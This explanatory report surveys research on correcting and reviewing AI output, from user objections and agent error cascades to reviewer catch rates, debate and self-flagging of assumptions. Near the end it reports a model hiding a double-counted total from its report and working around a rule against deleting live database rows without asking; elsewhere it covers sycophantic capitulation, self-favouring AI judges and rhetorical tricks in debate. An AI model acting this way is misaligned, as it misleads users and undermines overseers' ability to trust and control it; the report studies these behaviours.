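In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) measured how much a user's objection adds to a plain request to improve an answer. They had a model plant four kinds of error, one at a time, in answers to 500 difficult questions on subjects such as software and mathematics. Two models then revised the 2,000 faulty answers with and without an objection that explained how to fix the error. On a smaller sample, they tested objections that identified the error but not the fix, and objections that said only that the answer was wrong.

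| Model that revised the answer | No objection | "It's wrong" | What is wrong | How to fix it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% fixed | 89.7% | 92.8% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model | 49.2% fixed | 59.5% | 65.9% | 80.8% |

Gemini fixed most of the errors without any objection. A bare objection removed about a quarter of the errors that would have remained, and an objection that explained the fix removed about two thirds. Qwen improved more, but it still left 19% of the errors uncorrected after the objection explained the fix. The next table shows how many percentage points a full explanation added for each kind of error.

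| Planted error | Gain for Gemini 3 Flash | Gain for Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect reversed | 10.6 | 26.3 |
| Essential detail left out | 9.9 | 31.6 |
| Wrong name, number or other item | 9.7 | 35.7 |
| Logic reversed | 7.0 | 32.7 |

The model that planted each error also wrote these objections, in the style of someone typing quickly, so they were all justified. The team also tested 1,000 objections that people had made in real conversations. Gemini resolved 89% of the problems with these objections and 70% without them, while Qwen resolved 53% with them and 26% without. The figures for real conversations are less certain because an AI judge decided whether each revision had dealt with the objection, and its verdicts agreed only weakly with a human annotator's.

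A reader who asks another model to choose between two versions may also end up with the uncorrected one. Among the planted errors that Gemini 3 Flash fixed only when given the objection, a stronger Gemini model preferred the corrected answer just 54.6% of the time.

Planted errors are probably easier for models to fix than errors they made themselves, because the models may already be able to give the right answer. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) examined 81 trivia questions that Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model, had answered wrongly twice. Asking again corrected two of the answers, and starting a new conversation corrected none. When the user supplied the right answer, the model adopted it for 75% to 95% of the questions, depending on the wording. A wrong answer from the user could also displace a correct one, so this method depended on the user knowing the right answer.

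### Patching and rebuilding

*Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens after a user corrects a model's first interpretation of a request. In its example, a user wants to polish a memo for "tomorrow's review", and the assistant assumes the review is a board meeting. The user explains that the memo is for engineers who need to know why a software release failed. The assistant adds the causes, but the memo still reads like a presentation to the board.

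Lin and colleagues call it patching when a model edits an answer whose structure still rests on its old interpretation of the request. To rebuild the answer, the model would have to drop that interpretation and start again from the corrected request. Adding the word "commercial" to the adviser's lease memo would be a patch.

In a test of two 2025 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, 17.5% of final answers satisfied the request after researchers clarified it. When the researchers also told the models to discard their earlier assumptions and start again, the share rose to 27.5%, and traces of the old interpretation disappeared. The test was small, and one of the two models also judged the answers.

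Code was the hardest kind of work to correct. In the main experiment, when the clarification came after an ambiguous request, the models succeeded in 69.3% of writing tasks, 37.5% of planning tasks and 24.4% of coding tasks. An early assumption in code can determine how the data is stored and how the parts fit together, so changing one line rarely removes it. Models acknowledged the correction in 93.5% of coding tasks but revised their work in only 86.4%, so a reply that begins "You're right" is weak evidence that the error is gone.

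Asking a model to list its assumptions gives the user a chance to object earlier. In another small test, models committed to a wrong interpretation 40.0% of the time when they answered directly and 27.3% of the time when they listed their assumptions. Models that listed their assumptions could still act on a wrong one without waiting for confirmation. The rate fell to zero when the instructions made them ask before proceeding, which developers may be able to train models to do.

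Models can also change more than they were asked to. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026) describes an attempt to repair 578 faulty specifications for data tools. The researchers told the models which error to fix and showed them examples, but some repairs altered neighbouring parts and introduced new errors. A reader who asks for one correction therefore has to recheck parts of the draft that were already right.

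In *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025), programmers had a tool that checked whether a fix worked. When an AI-written fix failed, some of them tried small variations on it and got stuck in a loop of failed attempts. They knew the fix was wrong, but it gave them no sound idea to build on.

### Errors that later work builds on

An error that nobody notices can spoil work that would otherwise have been correct. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten coding agents 280 chains of 20 requests, drawn from the histories of 140 real software projects. Each agent started every request in a new conversation, with the code as it stood after the previous request. Hidden tests checked the code after every request, but the agents never saw the results.

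The agents completed about 95% of requests that they attempted one at a time, but only 51% of the chains. Some of this gap would occur even if mistakes didn't spread, because twenty independent requests with a 95% success rate would all succeed only 36% of the time. The table gives better evidence that mistakes spread. It shows how often the next request failed, depending on how many earlier ones were still broken, averaged across the ten agents.

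| Earlier requests still broken | Next request failed |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| 1 | 11.7% |
| 2 | 17.6% |
| 3 or more | 26.4% |

Difficult requests tend to come together, which explains part of the increase. But in a separate comparison, the agents failed the same requests 9 to 19 percentage points less often when they started from the developers' own code than when they started from code with an unnoticed mistake. Agent-written code that had passed the tests was nearly as good a starting point as the developers' code.

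After each failed request except the last, Cuadron and Gupta then told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair the code. This raised the average share of completed chains from 51% to 59%, with gains of between 1 and 22 points for individual agents. The message came from tests that caught every failure, so the gain would be smaller with a human reader who catches four errors in ten. The repairs also raised, by 3 to 9 points, the share of chains in which an agent broke something that had worked.

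More detailed feedback helped here too. In one experiment, GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, repaired 30% of its mistakes after a message saying only that the work was wrong, and 46% when the message also listed the failing tests. Repeating the less detailed message took about three rounds to match that, and after eight rounds GPT-5.6 had still repaired only 54%. A user who can describe what went wrong will therefore get corrections faster by doing so from the start than by repeating that the work is wrong.

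### When the user is wrong

All these objections were justified, but real users' objections often are not. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examined real conversations in which ChatGPT had disagreed with something the user believed. Users pushed back 19% of the time when the assistant was right and 24% when it was wrong. A GPT-based simulation of the same users pushed back 21% of the time when the assistant was right and 49% when it was wrong. An AI judge decided who was right, and a second judge found a wider gap for real users (14% and 27%). Even so, experiments with generated objections probably make users look better informed than they are.

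When a model gives in to a mistaken objection, it replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale* (2026) notes that a user who doubts a correct answer is also badly placed to notice that the new one is wrong.

*Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on questions that each model consistently got right or consistently got wrong. A simulated user disagreed up to three times without giving reasons, proposing a wrong answer when the model had been right and the correct answer when it had been wrong. The last column of the table, calculated from the other two, gives the share of objections that must be justified for objecting to correct more answers than it spoils.

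| Model | Gave up a correct answer | Accepted a right answer | Objections that must be justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 2.8% | 39.5% | 7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.0% | 46.0% | 8% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 52.7% | 83.0% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55.3% | 79.1% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.8% | 99.1% | 50% |

Llama accepted almost every correction, valid or not. GPT-6 Luna Pro rarely gave up a correct answer, but it also rejected about six in ten valid corrections. It accepted more valid corrections (69.7%) when users cited a textbook, but it also gave up 14.0% of its correct answers when users cited textbooks that don't exist. Telling GPT-6 Luna to change an answer only for good reasons made it less likely to do so, whether the user was right or wrong.

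Large commercial models have differed just as widely. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), the message "You are wrong!" cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's correct answers from 131 to 49 and GPT-5.2's from 133 to 114. Gemini 3 Pro's fell only from 169 to 166.

The last column of the table adapts a rule from *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026). If a model, when challenged, corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers and gives up a share *k* of its right ones, challenging every answer helps when the model's accuracy is below *c*/(*c* + *k*), or equivalently, when more than *k*/(*c* + *k*) of the challenged answers are wrong.

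Suppose 10% of a model's answers are wrong, and its user objects to 49% of the wrong answers and 26% of the correct ones, the rates at which Kaufman and Murali's programmers flagged incorrect and correct assertions. Only about 17% of her objections would be justified. If GPT-6 Luna Pro and DeepSeek responded to her as they did to Basta's simulated users, GPT-6 Luna Pro's accuracy would rise from 90% to about 91%, and DeepSeek's would fall to about 81%.

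A model responds better to an uncertain objection when it has room to reason. Lee asked small open models multiple-choice questions and then challenged every answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When Qwen3-4B could write only a few sentences before answering again, it corrected 12% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8% of its right ones. With about ten times as much space, it corrected 43% and abandoned 14%, and its overall accuracy rose by 5.7 points. The trivia questions in Tran's study depended on recall, which may be why asking again achieved so little there. A user who isn't sure of her objection can ask the model to work through the problem again, without suggesting an answer herself.

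### Catching errors in time

How much it helps to spot an error depends on what the model has already built on it. When Lin and colleagues gave models the same information in different orders, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 50.0% of the time when the clarification came before the ambiguous request and 42.8% when it came after. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 55.4% and 45.7%. The order may have had other effects too, but the results are consistent with a wrong interpretation being harder to correct than to prevent.

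Waiting for later work to expose an error is unreliable. Without a message reporting the error, Cuadron and Gupta's agents eventually fixed only 14% to 33% of their test failures. When GPT-6 Astra fixed a mistake straight after a message, it failed the next request 5% of the time, compared with 28% when the fix didn't work. The mistakes it fixed may have been less serious, so the difference probably overstates the benefit of fixing them. Cuadron and Gupta advise users to run or try each piece of work before asking for the next one.

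If an agent can test its own work, a user can reasonably object before she is certain the work is wrong. In one experiment with 100 chains, GPT-5.6 completed 44% without any messages and 60% when a message followed every failure. It completed 58% when the researchers also rejected one in ten correct pieces of work, but only 47% when they rejected half of them. A model that answers from memory can't run such a test and may accept a mistaken objection.

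The adviser should therefore ask about the lease before she asks for anything based on the memo. If the lease turns out to be commercial, she can start a new memo from the right facts. If she finds out only after her agent has completed the form and emailed the landlord, she also has to withdraw the notice and check whether the tenant still has time to give a valid one.

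## What raises the share of errors that reviewers catch?

An employer can try to raise the share of errors that reviewers catch by changing the task, choosing or training the reviewer, adding prompts or sources, or bringing in another AI system. Some of these measures lower the catch rate instead, and most also change how many false alarms reviewers raise or how long they take.

### The task and the reviewer

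Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested three changes to a checking task with 2,784 people recruited online. Each person saw ten tables from companies' emissions reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and decided whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they knew which ones were wrong. They varied three things:

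- Half of the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. The others only had to mark it.
- The first three figures were either all right or all wrong.
- Half of the participants could win a bonus of £0.75 if they scored in the top 10%.

The results cover the last seven figures, four of which were wrong.

People who had to supply a correction marked fewer figures as wrong. They accepted more errors but raised fewer false alarms. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for age, sex and other characteristics. The extra work probably discouraged some people from objecting. It may have helped others, who looked for the right figure and found that the AI had already given it. A final reader usually has to repair whatever she objects to, so she has the same reason to let a doubtful sentence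 stand. Beck and colleagues suggest having one person flag errors and another correct them, but they didn't test this.

The other two changes made little difference. People who started with three wrong figures were no more careful afterwards, which fits Jones's finding that an adviser's record matters little when people get no feedback on it. The bonus had no consistent effect either, perhaps because it was small and most people could not expect to win it. Rewards did more in Shaw and Nave's experiment, where people also learned immediately whether they were right.

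Participants' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than anything else Beck and colleagues measured. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered a survey about AI and automation. Those who viewed AI less favourably missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, although they raised more false alarms. The study did not assign these attitudes, so something else about the sceptics could explain their results. The sceptics also had an advantage in this task because more than half of the figures were wrong. If only one figure in 20 had been wrong, their extra false alarms might have outweighed the extra errors they caught.

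The kind of error affected how often participants caught it far more than any of the three changes did. They caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that broke a rule for what counts as a valid figure, although the rules were on every screen. In another table, the AI's figure was right but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know how companies account for electricity, and only 21% of participants accepted it. The adviser who has never handled a commercial lease similarly lacks knowledge that a bonus or a better form wouldn't give her.

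### Answering first

A reviewer who commits to an answer before seeing the AI's can compare the two. Committing first is one of several *cognitive forcing* methods, which make people think before they can accept a suggestion. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), which covers tools that protect people from manipulative chatbots, these methods have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have, at least in experiments with single decisions.

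Answering before seeing the AI's output protects people from its errors only if their first answer is right. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made diagnoses with and without an AI system. The system displayed a wrong diagnosis in 120 of the assisted readings, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched it in 93. In 81 of those 93, the unassisted diagnosis had also been wrong, so the matches are weak evidence of widespread automation bias. Keeping the unassisted diagnosis would have prevented only the other 12 errors. Always keeping it would also have left the diagnosis wrong in the 477 readings where pathologists corrected it with AI help.

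People who answer before seeing the AI's suggestion may hold on to their answers too firmly. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) seemed reluctant to accept AI suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the suggestions were right. Agreement from the AI can also reinforce a wrong first answer. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes an experiment in which this happened when pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour in a sample and the AI's estimate was close to their own mistaken one.

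Everett and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), that tested AI as a first and as a second opinion for doctors. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, though doctors working with the AI did not reliably beat the AI alone. These results are for overall diagnostic performance, so they don't show which order helps doctors catch more of the AI's errors.

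Writing a full answer before opening the memo would use up most of the time that the memo saves the adviser. It would be quicker to write down only the facts that the answer depends on, starting with the type of lease, but the experiments above didn't test anything so brief.

### Prompts that force a pause

Other forcing methods interrupt the reader after the draft has appeared. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of prompt with 214 people. For each of five writing tasks, participants reviewed an AI's plan and the draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

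One group had to pick a step in the plan and identify the assumption behind it. A second had to choose the most important step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third did both, and a control group clicked a button to proceed. Everyone then wrote feedback on the AI's work, and the researchers checked whether the feedback identified the error or, when there was none, raised a false alarm.

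The experiment doesn't establish that the assumption prompt raises the catch rate, though the prompt should suit errors like the one in the lease memo. People who had it missed significantly fewer errors than people who had the "what if" prompt, and their feedback was more accurate overall. But they did not do significantly better than the control group, the comparison that matters to an employer deciding whether to add the prompt. In a further analysis that adjusted for the task and for differences between participants, the odds of accurate feedback were less than half as high with the assumption prompt as with no prompt.

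The design of the prompt may have been part of the problem. GPT-4o wrote the assumptions that participants could choose from, although they could also write their own. A model that treats a lease as residential without identifying this as an assumption might leave it off the list. A reader who works through the list might then think she has checked all the assumptions.

The prompts did not make the work feel significantly harder, but participants wrongly rated the "what if" prompt as the more helpful one. Ghosh and colleagues discuss earlier work by Buçinca and colleagues in which the methods that reduced over-reliance most were often those people found most frustrating. According to *AI Watchdog*, three forcing methods did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations when 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The methods worked especially badly for people who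 don't enjoy effortful thinking.

### Explanations, sources and tests

An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, as Jones's conversations did, rather than expose bad reasoning. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. *AI Consilium* reports an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm.

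Cited sources can make readers less careful, even though they should make checking quicker. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions alone and then again with a language model's answer and its cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table shows how they responded when the model disagreed with them, grouped by whether they judged that a cited source supported the model's answer.

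| Physician's response | No supporting source | Supporting source |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted the model's answer when it was right | 34% | 77% |
| Resisted the model's answer when it was wrong | 92% | 35% |

When physicians rated a source as supporting the model's advice, they rejected far less good advice but also accepted far more bad advice. Some may have given that rating because the answer had already convinced them, so the sources may not have caused the whole difference. If they did, and if right and wrong answers came with sources equally often, sources would improve physicians' final answers only when the model was right in more than 57% of the cases where it and the physician disagreed. A good model would easily exceed that, but sources would still make reviewers much worse at catching its remaining errors.

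The lease memo could have the same effect, because its citation is real and supports the notice period. The adviser also needs to see which leases the section covers, so a link to the definition of a residential lease would help her more than a link to the notice period.

Tests have a similar limitation. A programmer could rerun the supplied example in seconds but still missed the billing defect unless the test included a refund. *AI Watchdog* mentions a more promising design for data analysis, which breaks the task into smaller goals and assumptions that the user can edit. This helped people verify and steer the AI's work, probably because they could see the assumptions.

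### Practice on known errors

Seeded errors can train reviewers who are told afterwards which ones they missed. The clearest sign of this is in Dissanayake's experiment, where programmers caught far more silent defects after seeing their results from the first round, although practice may also have helped. The second round followed straight after the first, so the experiment doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

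Seeing errors without feedback seems to help much less, judging by Beck and colleagues' study, in which some participants saw three wrong figures at the start. General training in finding errors may not be enough either, since reviewers in the BMJ's training trial missed most of the major errors.

An employer could mix seeded errors into ordinary work and tell reviewers promptly about each one they miss. Unlike most remedies, this would also measure the catch rate. Preparing and reviewing the errors takes time, and somebody has to make sure no seeded error reaches a client. The practice may also teach reviewers to find only the kinds of error the employer thought to plant.

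### Help from another model

An AI assistant might help reviewers as AI output grows longer and harder to judge. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested this in October 2026 with 416 people, who made 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items. The items included factual questions, reasoning problems, plans that might be unsafe for an agent to carry out, and conversations in which a model might be lying. The researchers chose tasks that both people and models often got wrong. Three people judged each item in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the group's answer.

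One form of help used Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, to suggest up to three answers with a short reason for each. The answers appeared in random order, without the model's confidence in them, so that people would not simply pick the one the model rated highest. The other form used Google's Gemini to divide the item into smaller questions, answer those it had high confidence in and leave the rest to the person. The person could also edit Gemini's answers and review its final response.

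| Help | Items | Share of all items | Correct without help | Correct with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answers | Sonnet right | 65.3% | 76% | 84% |
| Suggested answers | Sonnet wrong | 34.7% | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Suggested answers | All | 100% | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Smaller questions | Gemini right | 63.4% | 78% | 89% |
| Smaller questions | Gemini wrong | 36.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Smaller questions | All | 100% | 62.5% | 64.5% |

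The overall results barely changed because two large changes nearly cancelled out. With Sonnet's suggestions, people gained 7.3 percentage points on the 65.3% of items that Sonnet got right and lost 16.1 points on the 34.7% that it got wrong:

0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1 ≈ −0.8.

With Sonnet's help, people's overall accuracy fell from 62.5% to 61.7%. With Gemini's help it rose slightly, because a gain of 11.5 points on the items Gemini got right outweighed a loss of 14.4 points on the items it got wrong. In both cases people's answers moved closer to the model's. Someone who looked only at overall accuracy would miss that people were correcting far fewer of the model's errors. Without help, they were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all items, compared with about 7% with help.

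When people judged agents' plans, they recognised 89.7% of a set of detailed unsafe plans without help, 81.2% with Sonnet's suggestions and 84.9% with Gemini's smaller questions. Both kinds of help made them better at recognising safe plans, so they raised fewer false alarms. Some forms of help also made the work take much longer, without consistently improving accuracy.

Offering alternatives did not solve the problem. When Sonnet's top suggestion was wrong but another was right, people who picked a suggestion chose the right one only 11% of the time on a set of items about lying and 16% on a set about values. Picking at random among the three would have been right more often, so the wrong suggestions must have been more convincing. Gemini often left people little to contribute. On questions about different cultures, it filled in 96% of the smaller questions and left none blank in 86.5%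 of sessions.

Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational and don't claim that the help caused the changes. The table also sorts items by the answer each model gave when working alone, which was not always the advice people saw. On two sets of questions, for example, the models could search the web when working alone but not when helping. This may partly explain why accuracy on one of those sets fell by 26.3 points with Sonnet's suggestions. On another set, about bias and fairness, both forms of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points, so the effect depends heavily on the task.

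Independent readers could still add to Sonnet's accuracy. If someone could always tell whether to believe Sonnet or the people who worked without help, accuracy would rise from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. The team tried 260 ways of choosing between the two, mostly by comparing how confident each was. Even with the best-performing rule for each way, accuracy averaged 0.3 points lower than that of the better source alone.

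### Research that confirms the answer

Reviewers who have time to investigate may still not look for evidence against the draft. *Confirmation bias* is the tendency to look for and favour information that supports one's existing beliefs. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw an answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4, then researched each question online for about 20 minutes without AI. They knew that the model's answers were usually but not always right.

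GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. After the equivalent of about 16 hours of research each, participants were right on 73% or 74%, so they would have done slightly better by accepting every answer unchecked. Research made them more confident in both right and wrong GPT-4 answers, though the increase was smaller for wrong ones. One participant found nothing that disputed the AI's answer and concluded that it was correct, which is reasonable only if the search would have found any error.

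To guide their research, half of the participants also had a list of six questions from GPT-4, which had also written the answers they were checking. The list did not help. Participants who had it averaged 73%, compared with 74% for those without it. Experts reviewed the lists for the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong and thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

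Recchia's team also re-examined an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model did better than either people alone or the model alone. On factual questions, participants who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This strategy can raise the combined score without anyone catching errors outside their knowledge.

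Another proposal, *debate*, has two models argue for opposite answers so that each exposes the other's mistakes. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, October 2026) tested how easily rhetoric could sway the people who judge such debates. Each of 369 people read two AI debaters' arguments about a detective story. One debater accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect, and both had to stick to the facts of the story. In most debates, one side also used a trick: extra length, jargon, faulty logic, or an early claim meant to anchor the judge.

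These tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether that side was right or wrong. The sample was too small to show which of the four worked. Only 30% of participants identified the side that had used a trick. Of those, 48% believed that side, compared with 63% of the others. Speaking order mattered more than the tricks. Participants identified the culprit 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

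The researchers kept only debates in which the trick had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so these debates may be more misleading than most. They also did not test people without a debate, so their results don't show whether debate is better than a single AI's argument. Participants who based their explanation of the verdict on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who based it on other things, such as motive. This is only a correlation, but it fits Shi and colleagues' suggestion that reviewers may do better when an assistant supplies evidence without a verdict.

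### AI reviewers on their own

An AI system can also search for errors on its own and give its findings to the reader. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI systems on 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. Some of the errors were made by deleting essential information. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors, and the worst, a commercial reviewing tool, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. Running the same model three times found nothing new, so the improvement came from combining different systems.

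These catch rates look high next to that of the BMJ's reviewers, who found a third of the major errors, though the papers and errors were different. The reviews were also cheap. GPT-5.5 cost about 30 cents a paper, or four cents for each error it caught. The most expensive tool cost about $50 a paper and caught 57 errors, but it found the most errors that other systems had missed.

The test did not measure false alarms, which probably determine how useful such reviews are to a person. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments and caught 71 errors. Many of the other comments may have been valid, because the original papers had flaws of their own. The 11 systems on the leaderboard made 3,641 comments in total, or about 364 a paper. Even with many duplicates, someone would have to decide which comments were right, which would take about six hours a paper at a minute per comment.

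All seven errors that no system caught were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. As with Panko's groups of students, adding more reviewers of the same kind is unlikely to solve this problem.

AI reviewers miss some errors because they haven't been told what requirements the work must meet. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) put AI agents through simulated days in office jobs. Each task came with specific requirements, such as not offering an advertiser a new slot before the sales manager agreed. Five AI models that weren't given these requirements then read the records of 446 workdays and judged whether the agent had handled the day well. The table compares their verdicts with those of a judge that had the requirements.

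| AI judge | Rejected failed workdays | Rejected successful workdays |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 69% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38% | 13% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 30% | 5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 30% | 14% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 22% | 3% |

GPT-6.2 Astra caught the most failures but also raised the most false alarms. When the judges approved a failed workday, they had often been given the evidence of the failure. For requirements that human reviewers had rated as fair, the judges ignored the lapse in 47% of their explanations and described it approvingly in 39%. In the rest, they recognised a problem but approved the workday anyway. Three of the five judges were also 24 to 33 percentage points more lenient towards agents that ran on their own model, which is a reason to choose a reviewer from a different developer.

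The requirements made a large difference. When GPT-6.2 Astra was given them in a separate test on 60 workdays, it agreed with the main judge in 178 of 180 comparisons. People who reviewed individual requirements without seeing the main judge's rulings agreed with it 93% of the time. These tests don't show how much a list of requirements would help a human final reader, but it would give her points to check that the draft doesn't supply. The adviser would need to write "confirm whether the lease is residential or commercial" only once, and she or an AI checker could then apply it to every memo.

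## Can a model be trained to flag its own unwarranted assumptions?

The adviser can put the type of lease on her checklist only if she knows it matters. If she has never handled a commercial lease, the model would have to raise the point itself. A *flag* is a notice from the model that a particular claim or assumption in its output may be wrong. In the lease memo, "This assumes that the lease is residential" would be enough.

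To write that sentence, the model needs information about its own assumption, and its training must have rewarded it for passing such information on. An assumption can go unflagged in several ways:

- The model could list the assumption if someone asked, but nobody did.
- The model never represented the assumption as a choice. It wrote about residential leases because most similar questions concern them, and no alternative played any part.
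- The model registered that the lease type was missing and wrote the memo as if it knew.

Rewarding disclosure can help when the model has the information but leaves it out. A model that never represented the lease type as a choice has nothing to disclose, so it would first have to learn to look for its own assumptions.

### What models can report about their own answers

*Calibration* is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, 90% of the claims it gives 90% confidence are correct. But calibration alone doesn't help a reader decide which claims to check. A model that gives every claim 90% confidence and is right nine times in ten is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong claims. To help the reader, the model has to be less confident in the claims it gets wrong.

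Some evidence comes from tests in which models can decline to answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a pre-release test on factual questions from 41 topics, which the model could answer only from memory. Opus 5 gave 11% more correct answers than the earlier Opus 4.8 and 6% more wrong ones. If these are percentage points, the share of questions it declined fell by about 17 points, and about a third of the additional answers were wrong. Its score, the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, still improved. But when the model gives a wrong answer instead of saying "I don't know", the reader loses a sign of where to check.

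Anthropic also found "a surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. In these cases, the model had some information about its own unreliability that its answer didn't convey.

Another test is closer to the lease memo. For its June 2026 system card on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, Anthropic wrote 500 prompts that refer to something missing, such as a file that was not attached. The model should respond by asking for the missing material. Mythos 5 avoided inventing it in 82% of cases, compared with 91% to 94% for three earlier models. Anthropic links this decline to the model's greater readiness to attempt answers, which also raised the number of factual questions it got right. A missing attachment is easier to notice than a missing lease type, because the prompt mentions the attachment.

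The same system card describes a test that puts each false premise in a direct question, such as whether something exists, and in an indirect one, such as how people usually apply it. A model that rejects the premise only when asked directly has the relevant information but still accepts the premise in the indirect question, much as people did with the Moses question. Opus 4.8 rejected false premises most consistently, followed by Mythos 5.

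### Asking a model what it assumed

The most direct way to find out what a model has assumed is to ask it. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked models about their assumptions about the user. The models described the three most likely things a user might be thinking or wanting and gave a probability for each. They also scored nine specific assumptions from 0 to 1, such as that the user is right or wants reassurance.

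When users asked for personal advice or described a conflict, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the models' lists. That assumption is often unwarranted and resembles what people expect from each other. For one set of questions phrased to invite reassurance, 94% of people's responses indicated that someone asking another person would mainly want comfort or validation, compared with 58% when people imagined asking an AI.

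Cheng's team then tested whether these lists reflected anything inside the models. They trained *probes*, simple formulas that predict an assumption's score from a model's internal activity as it reads a prompt. Given a high-scoring prompt and a low-scoring one, probes on a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama ranked them correctly 81% to 85% of the time. Adding or subtracting the pattern a probe had found also changed how much the model reassured users.

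This doesn't prove that the lists accurately describe what the model assumed. Some probes used only Llama's internal activity to predict scores that GPT-4o or Gemini had given. Their success suggests that they detect features of the prompt that any of these models would respond to. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the patterns might capture related features of language, and they don't claim that the listed assumptions are beliefs.

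The method also worked less well for factual assumptions. One of the datasets contains questions that rest on a false belief about cancer, including one from a woman who asks how soon her husband can travel after his colostomy. When asked to score its assumptions, Gemini gave the maximum score to the assumption that the user was right and described her premise as completely reasonable. Changing the internal patterns had little effect on answers to such questions, perhaps because the models lacked the medical knowledge to correct them. Similarly, a model that hasn't learned that commercial leases follow different rules could list "the lease is residential" only by luck, and couldn't identify it as important. Even after listing an assumption, a model may still rely on it in its answer, like the models that listed a wrong interpretation and then acted on it.

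### Assumptions that stay hidden

Anthropic has looked for information that models represent but don't disclose, using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. In one task, an early version of Opus 5 audited expenses and noticed that two rules covered the same receipt, so adding both charges would count it twice. In its visible reasoning, it planned to include both and mention the overlap, but its final report gave the double-counted total without mentioning the overlap. The tool's descriptions from the same point included the idea that a grader probably wouldn't care, although nobody had mentioned a grader.

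In another task, a rule stopped the model from deleting rows in a live database. The model worked around the rule instead of asking the user to decide. The tool's descriptions from just before it acted suggested that the model represented the user as having approved the deletion. The user had not approved it, and the model never mentioned approval, so a supervisor who read its reasoning would not have seen the assumption.

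Such examples are suggestive at most, because the tool can describe things that aren't there, and Anthropic does not treat the descriptions as a reliable account of what a model is thinking. But they show why searching a model's visible reasoning for doubts missing from its answer isn't enough.

### Why ordinary training discourages flags

Developers train models partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader may be a person, another model or a set of automatic tests. When the grader can't tell whether an answer is right, the score depends on whether the answer looks right.

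Suppose the grader of the lease memo doesn't know the type of lease either. A confident memo gets nine points out of ten, and one that opens with a caveat gets eight because it seems less decisive. Over many such comparisons, the model learns to leave out the caveat. The grader didn't mean to discourage honesty, but couldn't tell that the caveat was the most useful sentence in the memo.

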